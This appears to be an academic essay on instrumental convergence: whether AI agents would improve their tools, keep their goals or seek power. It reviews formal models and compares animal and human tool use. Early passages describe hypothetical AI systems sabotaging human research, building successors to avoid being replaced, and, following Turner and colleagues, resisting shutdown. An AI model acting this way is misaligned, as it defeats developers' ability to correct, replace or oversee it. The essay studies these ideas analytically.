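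Whether a system would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor (giving it the right goals). Salib thinks that recognising the risk will come first and alignment last. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be the easier problem, AI systems could improve themselves safely by their own standards. But people could probably then solve it too, and could give those systems acceptable goals from the start.

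AI systems might still improve themselves to keep up with one another, though Salib argues that they may be better than people at agreeing to stop, because they could show one another their code and there may be very few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. People tend to stop running old models when they have better ones, so an existing system would have a second reason to prevent new ones.

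### How far the argument reaches

Many improvements don't create anything with goals of its own. A faster compiler or a better microscope can't compete with the system that uses it. Critics have made this point about extra memory, faster processors and better algorithms that a system could prove safe for its own goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly low-risk, but replies that it might require something as conspicuous as a chip factory, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. He is also wary of copies of the system, because large organisations often behave in ways that none of their members want.

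These replies count somewhat against drastic changes, but very little against ordinary tools. An AI system worried about its successors would have more reason to work on compilers, instruments and better procedures. If Salib is right, this worry may therefore affect how capabilities grow more than how much they grow. Omohundro's imagined proxy agents would be an exception, because an agent that can take over its maker's work may have different goals from its maker.

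Holding back may also be less safe than the model assumes. In the model, the original system was sure to make 100 units if it left itself alone. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of its developers replacing it almost at once, and that building a successor would prevent this. The system can then expect only about 50 units if it carries on as before, so a successor is worth building if the chance of keeping the goal is above 0.37, and the system might reasonably take a risk that a secure one would refuse. If the developers would stop the work on the successor too, the threshold stays at about 0.74.

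Selection could defeat the argument even if nearly every system followed it. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, KvmanThinking (2025) raised much the same difficulty as Salib, that an AI system risks altering its goals when it alters itself. A commenter, faul_sname, replied that if 99 out of 100 agents decline to build a successor for this reason, the hundredth will build it. KvmanThinking objected that an agent with any goals at all would care whether its successor shared them. Faul_sname answered with the example of a present-day AI agent asked to speed up a GPU program. The agent will probably reorder the calculations and test that the results stay the same, but it is very unlikely to investigate whether someone will use the program to train a competitor.

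Another participant, Josh Snider, added that developers will have AI systems improve AI whether or not the systems have a reason to, and that earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT had already helped create later ones. This doesn't refute Salib's prediction about what AI systems would do if they could choose, but it makes the prediction less reassuring, because developers have mostly made that choice.

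*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view to Salib's. It argues that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. This is true when the improvement leaves the system's aim unchanged, but Salib asks how often a system could be sure that it would.

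### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

Salib's argument works only if an agent cares whether its goal survives. Bostrom and Omohundro thought that a rational agent normally would care. Southan, Ward and Semler (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, 2025) deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's ends from choosing one's ends for good reasons, and argue that only the first matters here, because the instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to hold for agents with any ends.

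Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She didn't fail to pursue the goal on Monday, because nobody had offered her any cake, or on Tuesday, because she no longer had the goal. They argue that she therefore never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

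An obvious objection is that an agent acts irrationally when she decides to give up her goal. A critic illustrates this with Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. If she doesn't press it, the wall will stay unfinished. On the first day she still wants a blue wall, and she must press the button to get one, so not pressing it seems irrational.

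Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to cause yourself to lack the means to your goal later. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal when it goes unachieved. The critic replies that irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, and that Marian fails to take them on the first day, whatever she wants on the second. This seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue, but it is less clear if she only wants to avoid failing at whatever goals she has at the time.

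Other critics expressed the difference as two ways of adding up the value of future days. Let V₀ measure how well a situation serves the agent's present goal, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the situations it expects on each future day. One kind of agent tries to maximise V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …, so it judges every later day by the goal it has now, and it will usually protect that goal. The other tries to maximise V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …, judging each day by whatever goal it will have on that day. Southan answers that the argument isn't about any particular formula. Southan claims only that giving up a goal isn't irrational, not that AI systems will do so, and agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational, since it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, likewise finds that instrumental rationality creates a bias towards preserving one's desires, even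 when those desires are random.

So the timing problem removes a guarantee more than it changes what we should expect. It leaves room for rational agents that don't care what their successors want. In the model, an agent that judges the future by its present goal needs the 0.74 chance of keeping that goal for improvement to be worthwhile. For an agent that judges each day by the goal it will have then, a successor's new goal is no loss in itself, so if the new goal is no harder to serve, the agent needs only the original 30 days of work ahead of it. But as one critic noticed, if this second agent can rewrite its goals, it can give itself one that is very easy to achieve, and then it may not need better tools.

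## Would most possible goals favour better tools?

An agent that can give itself an easy goal may not need better tools, but Bostrom's thesis is about agents whose goals we don't know. People often shorten its "wide range of final goals" to "most goals", but we can't check a claim about most goals by counting them. For every goal that using a lathe would serve, such as making a hundred chair legs, there is another it would defeat, such as making them without a lathe. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other.

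To make sense of "most", we have to decide what goals can be about and how likely each one is. The answer depends heavily on those decisions, as a small example shows.

### An agent with two steps

An agent stands at position 0 on a line and has two steps. An ordinary step moves it by −1, 0 or +1. It may instead spend its first step building a tool, which lets it move to any position from −4 to +4 on its second step.

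Suppose the agent's goal is to finish at a particular position, which is equally likely to be any of the nine from −4 to +4. With two ordinary steps, the agent can reach only the five positions from −2 to +2, but with the tool it can reach all nine. Building the tool never prevents the agent from reaching its goal, and four of the nine goals require it. If the agent tosses a coin whenever both routes would work, it builds the tool with probability 13/18, or about 72 per cent.

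Suppose the goal is a complete history, which includes what the agent does at each step as well as where it ends up. One such goal is to step right and then step back. Of the 18 possible histories, nine consist of two ordinary steps and nine begin with building the tool. If each is equally likely to be the goal, the agent builds the tool half the time and takes each of the three ordinary first steps one time in six.

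| What the goal names | Goals the tool can serve | Goals ordinary steps can serve | Chance of building the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A final position | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 13/18 |
| A complete history | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 1/2 |

An agent that only wants to be at +1 doesn't care how it gets there, so the tool adds destinations without taking any away. An agent that wants to walk there one step at a time has no use for the same tool. If we count goals like that separately, they balance the goals that include using the tool. Most people who want a bridge care much more about the bridge than about the order in which the builders tighten the bolts, but the woodworker with the grandfather's chisels shows that some goals include the method.

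### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) avoids the counting problem by proving what an agent would do if its goals met certain conditions. The paper's model universe consists of separate regions. At each moment the agent chooses an action in every region, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. Actions can use up or produce resources. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total.

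"Resource" has a broad meaning here and can include technology. A smelter, for example, would be a resource the agent needs before it can turn ore into metal. In this model, a better tool is one that adds to the actions the agent can take.

The theorems are about a region whose final state doesn't matter to the agent, such as a stretch of desert. Suppose a plan for the desert yields more resources than it uses, as building solar panels does when they produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch". If the agent can carry it out with resources its best overall plan leaves unused, at least one of its best plans includes gathering resources from the desert. This result is weak, because the agent may gain nothing from those resources. But if they would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans include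 gathering them. This also holds for an agent that cares about the desert, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that these theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The conditions are close to the third step of Bostrom's argument, that better technology is usually worth the resources it takes. The theorems make this step precise, but they don't establish how often it is true.

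The model also leaves out most of the reasons an agent might have for keeping its old tools. The agent has preferences only about the final state, not the methods used to reach it, and it can take as many actions as it likes before it stops, so it doesn't matter if a tool takes a century to build. The agent also works out the best plan exactly, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept no real system could do. Because the agent is outside the universe it acts on, they can represent improvements to its thinking only crudely, for example by letting it act more often once it has certain resources.

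Their worked example has energy but no tools. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, which it doesn't care about. It can burn a bit for a unit of energy and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the region it doesn't care about has 100 bits and there are 100 zeros elsewhere, it will burn essentially all 100 bits. With a tool that turned two zeros into 1s for each unit of energy, it would need to burn only 50. So although acquiring resources and improving technology both count as convergent goals, an agent with better technology may take fewer resources.

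### Counting by shuffling rewards

Turner and colleagues do count goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad sets out a simplified form of their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of a reward one step later. This is the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

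Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's ability to collect rewards from there, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s. Subtracting R(s) means the agent gets no credit for the state it is already in. The fraction in front stops the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

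Here, a claim holds for "most" rewards if, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards support the claim as oppose it. Suppose an agent can reach three rooms through a workshop and a fourth through a plain door, and must stay in whichever room it enters. One room has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. Leaving aside the workshop and the door themselves, the reward can be in any of the four rooms, and three of those placements favour going through the workshop.

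Their general result is that, for most rewards, one state has at least as much power as another if the futures open from it include a relabelled copy of those open from the other. For most rewards, moving to the state with more futures is also at least as likely to be the best action, provided no third action leads to the same places. In their main example, an agent can enter a large room, enter a smaller one or shut down, and shutdown is a single state it can never leave. For most rewards, entering either room is at least as likely to be the best choice as shutting down. They inferred that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off, and conjectured that the agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

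This model has no tools as such, and the nearest thing to a better tool is a state with more futures open from it, such as owning a lathe. That fits technology that lets an agent make new things, but not technology that only makes it more efficient. Suppose a new engine takes the agent to the only place it can go, but one step sooner. The theorem doesn't apply, because neither the set of futures with the engine nor the set without it contains a copy of the other. We also wouldn't expect the engine to help an agent with random rewards. The agent would spend one more step at the destination and one less on the way, and a place on the way is as likely to have a high reward as the destination is. Speed matters to the agent with the hundred-day calculation because it values the answer and not the days spent calculating.

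### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad mainly objects to using these theorems to argue that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, a much stronger claim than that keeping options open is useful. One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown and only conjecture a connection with gathering resources. His other two objections also apply to tools.

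One of them is about how the theorems count options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of the futures in either room, so for most rewards, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be the best action as entering a room. Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, in which case people could make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

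The same thing can happen to the agent with two steps. Suppose it can hum one of ten tunes during its second step, but only if it stood still on its first. The three histories that begin with standing still become 30, and the total rises from 18 to 45. The chance of building the tool falls from a half to a fifth, while the chance of standing still first rises from a sixth to two-thirds. Few people would conclude that standing still is a convergent instrumental goal. The tunes make no difference if goals depend only on final positions.

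The offer of a Dreamland is less convincing as a safety measure, because an agent that leaves for Dreamland is no use to the people who built it. They would train it to prefer its work, and its rewards would then no longer be randomly assigned. But the objection to counting futures is good. Anyone who argues that better tools serve most goals because they open up more futures has to explain why those futures differ in ways the agent would care about.

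Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose it values shutdown at 3 and no other state at more than 2. It will shut itself down if it can, even though most shuffles of those numbers would lead it to do something else. The shuffles are evidence about its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with different values, which depends on where its values came from.

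### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) starts from what Bostrom calls the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Gallow suggests treating an agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires if the thesis is right and nobody has designed them.

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving each possible world, a complete way things might turn out, a number for how much the agent values it. The agent's desires are drawn at random if they meet three conditions. Every world has the same expected value. Each world's value is as likely to be above that expected value by a given amount as below it by the same amount. And we can learn nothing about how much the agent values some worlds from how much it values the others.

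A world in this sense includes what the agent does, so Gallow's goals are like goals over complete histories in the two-step example. Gallow defines worlds this way because an agent calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work, and we shouldn't rule that out in advance. Many formal studies, including those by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues, instead allow different choices to lead to the same world, as Gallow notes.

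It follows that for any two actions A and B in a single decision, random desires are exactly as likely to favour A as B. Let P_A(W) be the probability of world W if the agent does A, and let D(W) be how much it values W. The difference between the expected utilities of A and B is the sum, over all worlds, of

[P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W).

The average value cancels out because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. This leaves a sum of independent quantities, each symmetrically distributed around zero. The sum is therefore also symmetric around zero, so it is as likely to favour A as B.

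Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think an agent more likely than not to make choices that promote technological innovation, or its own survival, cognitive enhancement or resource acquisition. Gallow adds that even useful things may have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. Some people reply that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks small already assumes something about its desires. This answer is only partly right, because an agent that can build a tool in a minute instead of a week has more time left for whatever else it wants, although it might still hate building tools.

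Gallow finds some biases when there are more than two options, or several decisions in a row. Besides the bias towards keeping one's desires, Gallow finds one towards actions that leave less to chance, at least when the random values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). An action with ten equally likely outcomes is worth the average of ten random numbers, which is usually middling. An action with one certain outcome could be worth much more or much less, so it is more often the best or the worst of several options. In one illustration with three actions, the chances of being best are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

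This bias may count slightly against inventing things, since the results are hard to predict. A well-tested tool might make the agent's work more predictable, but the bias concerns the predictability of history as a whole, which a reliable drill may barely affect.

The other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days and can take only one. If it has random desires and knows what is coming, it will let the first prize go nine times out of ten, because that prize has only a one in ten chance of being its favourite.

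Tools often allow more choices too, but not always. If the tool in the two-step example could only take the agent to +4, just one history in ten would begin with it. A bias towards more choices can also favour a dangerous option over a safe one. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is much more likely to play, because more of its possible plans begin with playing.

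### The argument over "improve-technology"

A commenter on Gallow's earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of the models included anything like improving technology. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, in which an agent has a million time steps and can make a small edit to one number at each step. The agent can also improve its technology, which makes its later edits more powerful. The commenter expected that most agents with random goals would improve their technology early and use the extra power later.

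Gallow replied that it was hard to tell what would happen in this world. Improving technology may lead to more choices, which would make an agent more likely to pursue it, but it may also leave more to chance, which would make an agent less likely to pursue it. But Gallow was confident that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred.

The commenter accepted this but said that it answered a different question. Suppose one plan is a million small edits, and another is "improve-technology" followed by 999,999 larger edits. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan, but nearly all of the best plans could still begin with "improve-technology". The commenter therefore suggested asking whether an agent's probability of choosing a particular first action is more than 1/n, where n is the number of first actions available.

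The two-step example shows how both of them can be right. As Gallow says, each complete history is equally likely to be the goal, with a chance of one in 18. But nine of the 18 begin with the tool, so the agent chooses it as a first step half the time, rather than the quarter of the time it would if all four first steps were equally likely. Half is exactly even odds, so Gallow's denial holds here too, but only just. If the agent has a third step, and can still build the tool only at the start, 81 of the 108 histories begin with it and the chance rises to three-quarters. Gallow allows for this in a more cautious final statement, that in some decisions an agent with random desires is no more likely than not to pursue most of the goals on Bostrom's list.

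So far the tool's advantage has come from having more histories. The commenter tried to remove that advantage by keeping the number of actions the same and changing only their size. Ordinary edits would change a number by 0.01, and improved edits would change it by 0.1. The world would also be fully predictable, so neither of the biases Gallow mentioned would apply. The commenter thought the larger edits would still be clearly beneficial, but granted that this depended a little on how one draws the desires.

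The answer depends a great deal on this. Suppose the tool in the two-step example allows only three second steps, to −4, 0 or +4. There are then 12 histories, three for each first step, so an agent with Gallow's random desires builds the tool one time in four, and the tool has no advantage. The commenter's world has 2,000 possible small edits, one up and one down for each number. If the agent could improve its technology only at the start, it would do so about one time in 2,001.

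The result changes if the agent values similar outcomes similarly. Suppose it cares only about where it finishes, and sees little difference between positions from −2 to +2, but sees −4 and +4 as quite different from those positions and from each other. If its favourite is equally likely to be the middle group, −4 or +4, it needs the tool two times out of three. The commenter had proposed drawing goals from a Gaussian process, a way of generating random functions that can give similar inputs similar values. Other readers of the draft also objected to Gallow's assumption that the values of different worlds are independent.

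The critics have a strong case, at least for goals like the ones people have. Someone who wants a bridge doesn't usually have a separate, unrelated opinion about the same bridge with one bolt tightened a second later. Gallow answered that treating such desires as independent was the most natural way to spread probability over unknown desires, and that anyone who objects should propose a better one. That is a fair demand, because anyone who assumes that an agent values similar worlds similarly is already claiming to know something about its goals.

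### When one tool gives more power than another

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replaces the independence assumption with weaker conditions on the agent's random goals. Swapping values between outcomes must not make a set of goals more or less likely, no range of values can be impossible, and the agent must care about something. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, meaning the ways it can distribute probability over final outcomes.

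If one option lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. The tool is such an option when goals are defined by final positions. If an option lets the agent do everything it could do before a little better, whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, and a very general tool might too.

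When goals concern complete histories, the tool and the ordinary steps never lead to the same outcome, so neither option's outcomes include the other's. Tarsney can still compare them by relabelling the histories, so that the three that follow any one ordinary step correspond to three of the nine that follow the tool. The agent is therefore at least as likely to choose the tool as that step.

Most real choices involve trade-offs. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options so that the ranking predicts which one agents with random goals will prefer. We can adapt the proof to a choice between two tools. Suppose a process has ten possible outcomes. A fault detector lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A jig lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to one in four and leaves the others at one in 12 each.

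An agent that would be happy with nine of the outcomes but finds the tenth disastrous should choose the detector, because the jig leaves a one in 12 chance of disaster. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes should choose the jig, which gives it a one in four chance of getting that outcome, compared with one in nine for the detector. We can't infer from Tarsney's conditions which kind of agent is more common, or therefore which tool a random agent would prefer.

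Tarsney expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power.

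### Better than what?

Bostrom describes convergent goals as ones that would increase an agent's chances of success, and Sharadin points out that this requires a comparison. Sharadin shows a problem with comparing actions to doing nothing by imagining Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing further. Under this comparison, doing nothing can't promote Artie's goal, because it can't have a better chance of success than itself.

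We might instead compare Artie's chances after an action with the chances just before it. Suppose Artie now wants tenure and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it by publishing regularly, 75 per cent by publishing occasionally, and almost none by never publishing. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so the chance of tenure beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would lower it to 75 per cent, so by this definition it would work against Artie's goal, even though it is far better than never publishing.

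Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative each time. Publishing now and then promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. If this is right, the claim that better tools promote most goals is incomplete without an alternative. In the two-step example, building the tool rather than stepping right promotes finishing at +4, but not finishing at +1, which the agent can be sure of reaching either way. Writing a faster program may help an agent compared with using the old one, even if downloading one would help more.

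Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival supports Bostrom's more alarming conclusion, that almost any goal would give a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources. The consequence for ordinary tools is milder. For many goals, building a tool may well be better than carrying on without one, but whether an agent should build it depends on what else it could do.

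### Goals that come from training

Developers train AI systems on tasks they have chosen, which makes some goals much more likely than others. One reader of Gallow's draft called the idea of "most goals" arbitrary at best, and argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often the actual training procedure produces them. Gallow considers it a fair concern that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

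Thorstad makes the point with a human example. When an old lady wants to cross the street, he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap those numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling the values lead to a crime. But this doesn't make it more likely that he would have become a criminal, because growing up doesn't shuffle people's values. Thorstad thinks a capable AI system could likewise learn acceptable values reliably, even from imperfect training.

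The objection is serious for any argument that predicts how real systems will behave just by counting possible goals. But it doesn't show that training will produce goals that better tools don't serve. When developers reward results and pay little attention to how they are achieved, the resulting goals may be more about final states than complete histories, and tools help most with goals about final states.

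Whether the two-step agent learns to build the tool then depends largely on its training tasks. If a developer trains it only to finish at −1, 0 or +1, it never needs the tool and may never learn to build it. If the developer trains it only to finish at +3 or +4, it can't succeed without the tool, so any version that learns the task will have learned to build the tool.

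## Do animals and human societies improve their tools whenever it would help them?

Natural selection has shaped how animals find food and perform other tasks for hundreds of millions of years, and most species still do these things without tools. Biro, Haslam and Rutz (2013), in *Tool use as adaptation*, report that biologists have documented tool use in less than 1 per cent of animal genera (groups of closely related species). The exceptions include sea urchins, insects, octopuses, birds and mammals, so tool use must have evolved many separate times. Toolmaking is even rarer, as Musgrave and Sanz note in *Animal Tool Use*.

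These figures depend on what counts as a tool. Most biologists use the definition in Shumaker and colleagues' catalogue of animal tool behaviour, which requires the animal to hold or directly manipulate an object, aim it properly, and use it to change something else (or itself) more efficiently. A chimpanzee that pushes a twig into a termite mound is using a tool, but a bird sitting in its nest is not. This definition is much narrower than one that counts anything an agent uses as a means, yet *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* describes its criteria as very broad. The catalogue contains nearly a thousand cases from about 1,750 sources, and a stricter test would exclude some of them. Some tool users are probably missing too, because nobody has watched most species closely, especially underwater.

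### Why so few animals use tools

Hunt, Gray and Taylor (2013) argue in *Why is tool use rare in animals?* that many animals don't use tools even when tools would help them. Termites and wood-boring larvae, for example, are rich foods that are very hard to reach without a tool, yet few species use one to get them. Hunt and colleagues call this an "excess of opportunity". They therefore reject what they call the lack-of-utility hypothesis, Hansell and Ruxton's 2008 proposal that tools would rarely do animals much good. They also point out that some insects and fish use tools, so there is no simple link between tool use and intelligence.

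An opportunity to use a tool isn't necessarily worth taking, though, because the animal could be feeding another way instead. In Shark Bay, Australia, some bottlenose dolphins wear sponges over their snouts for protection while they forage, and others never do. Researchers compared long-term calving records and found that the sponge users had neither more nor fewer calves than the others. So the advantages that Hunt and colleagues call obvious didn't show up in the only study Biro and colleagues knew of that had directly measured the effect of tool use on reproduction.

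Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, also complicate the idea that animals turn to tools when they need them. In a study that Biro and colleagues describe, the chimpanzees used tools when there were termites, ants or honey to gather, and didn't use them more when their preferred fruits were scarce. Both patterns would fit a rule that animals use tools when tools yield more than the alternatives, but this is hard to test because researchers would have to measure the returns from each way of feeding in different places and seasons.

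An animal's body and surroundings can also limit its use of tools. A dolphin has a streamlined body and no hands, and water slows any attempt to pound one object with another. In some species, tool use appears to be largely inherited. The behavior evolved over many generations, and the individual animal may have no way to improve the tool. Such an animal is still an agent in the broad sense, but it isn't looking for better ways to reach its goals.

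### What captive animals can do

Rooks are not believed to use tools in the wild. Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave four captive rooks a small pile of stones and a cylinder of water with a worm floating out of reach. All four birds dropped in stones until they could reach the worm, two of them on their first attempt (Yong, 2009, *Confirming Aesop*). In other experiments, rooks with no experience of tools used stones and sticks to get food, and even made hooks.

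*Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use*, a review, quotes the researchers' caution that the rooks may have begun dropping stones because earlier tasks had rewarded them for it. But in those tasks a single stone had been enough. This time the rooks needed several, and they didn't reach for the worm after each one, which suggests they were doing more than repeating a rewarded act.

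In *Aesop's fable 'the crow and the pitcher' more fact than fiction* (2009), Bird attributes the difference between captive and wild rooks to wild rooks being able to get enough food without tools. If so, an animal can have a goal and the ability to make a tool for it, yet have no reason to make one. In *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species* (2025), Giri and Garcia-Pelegrin suggest that this may be common across the crow family. At Singapore Zoo, they saw Sunda crows, which had no previous record of tool use, pull food from containers with a hooked stick.

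A larger experiment shows how much depends on an animal's circumstances. Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026), in *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, tested 48 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They set out a log with four narrow tubes, each 30 centimetres long, and put peanut butter at the bottom, too deep for the bonobos to reach with their fingers. Nobody at the sanctuary had ever seen these bonobos use sticks to extract food. In the first round of tests, the bonobos had to find or make tools from the surrounding vegetation. Months later, the researchers left sticks on the ground, and finally they put sticks in the tubes.

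During the experiment, 34 bonobos used tools and 30 made or modified them. At least once, 28 bonobos arrived at the log already carrying a tool or something suitable for making one, so they were apparently planning ahead. One group learned much faster than the other. In the first round, 11 of its bonobos, about half, got food with a stick, compared with two of the 27 in the other group. Bonobos were more likely to use tools after spending time near others who were using them, and when the researchers supplied the sticks.

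Young bonobos raised by humans used tools more than those with mothers in the group, possibly because a young bonobo with a mother nearby could eat peanut butter off her stick and had less need for its own. Adult females lost interest as the days passed, even though they knew the task better and sticks had become easier to get. Zanutto and colleagues suggest that the females may have come to think the peanut butter wasn't worth the effort.

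Wild bonobos live near the same kinds of termite mounds and army ants as chimpanzees do, but researchers haven't found them fishing for either. The experiment rules out a simple lack of ability, but it doesn't show what is missing in the wild. Captive apes have more free time and more contact with people who use tools, and either could contribute to the difference. The bonobos in the experiment clearly made tools, which is the third of the four steps from taking a means to improving tools for unknown future uses. The researchers recorded whether the bonobos modified their sticks, but not whether the sticks kept getting better.

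Even practised tool users may not invent a new technique when one would help. *Variation in cultural attitude, knowledge and individual motivational factors impact engagement* summarises earlier field experiments in which researchers put honey in a hole, where wild chimpanzees could reach it only with a tool. Chimpanzees from two Ugandan forests, Budongo and Kibale, relied on foraging techniques their own communities already had and developed no new ones. Other monkeys and apes do sometimes invent techniques. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between*, macaques living around a temple in Thailand have started flossing their teeth with human hair.

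### Cumulative culture

Humans use far more tools than any other animal, but individual people aren't especially good at inventing them. Biro and colleagues describe experiments in which children aged four to seven had to modify a tool to solve an unfamiliar problem. Extra time, verbal hints and a chance to explore the materials made no difference, but seeing someone else modify the tool helped a great deal.

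Most people therefore start with tools that others have worked out. In *cumulative culture*, each generation learns the previous generation's techniques and adds a few improvements, so the group eventually has tools that no single member could have invented. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of bone-tipped arrows from Tierra del Fuego, at the southern end of South America. Making one took 14 steps, seven different tools and four types of wood. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could ruin the arrow.

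Societies can also lose tools they once had. People reached Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, over a land bridge that rising seas covered between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the islanders had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and barbed fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. They found no bone tools less than about 3,500 years old.

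Henrich's explanation is that the island had too few people to keep difficult skills alive. In his model, everyone in a pool of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is imperfect, and the most likely result is worse than the original by an amount α. But results vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners get lucky and do better than the person they copied. The average level of skill then changes in each generation by

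−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first part is the loss from copying. The second is the benefit of choosing from many different attempts, which grows more and more slowly as the number of learners, N, increases. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577).

For a difficult skill with α eight times as large as β, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. A pool of 4,000 would gradually get better at it, while a pool of 800, Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania, would get worse. If α is only five times β, the threshold is about 83, and both populations would improve. The model can therefore explain how Tasmanians could lose complicated tools while slightly improving their stone ones, as Henrich believes they did. In the model, tools can get worse even though everyone tries to copy the best toolmaker available.

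### Did Tasmanians lose tools they needed?

Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, argues that the Tasmanians' tools were good enough for what they were doing. On this account, people drop a skill because they change how they get food or what technology they use, not because they run out of experts to copy. Henrich had already answered similar arguments by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is at least as cold. The people there also hunted seals and birds, but they used bows and specialised nets, and they sewed warmer clothes. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they were in regular contact with larger groups to the north. This is a good reply to the claim that such tools are useless on a cold coast, but one comparison can't separate the effect of population from the effects of other differences between the two places.

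Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) raise a more damaging objection, about the evidence for the loss itself, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say that bone points are the only type of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making things that were much harder to make, such as woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. If the problem had been a shortage of skilled people to copy, they should have stopped making the canoes first.

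Vaesen and colleagues also question whether a less skilful population would have to abandon a tool. If disease kills some members of a fishing community and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100, they may keep using the nets, since they have fewer people to feed. They could also practise more. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits, only two found that population size mattered. Several instead found more complex toolkits where food supplies were riskier, perhaps because people put more work into tools when failure has worse consequences.

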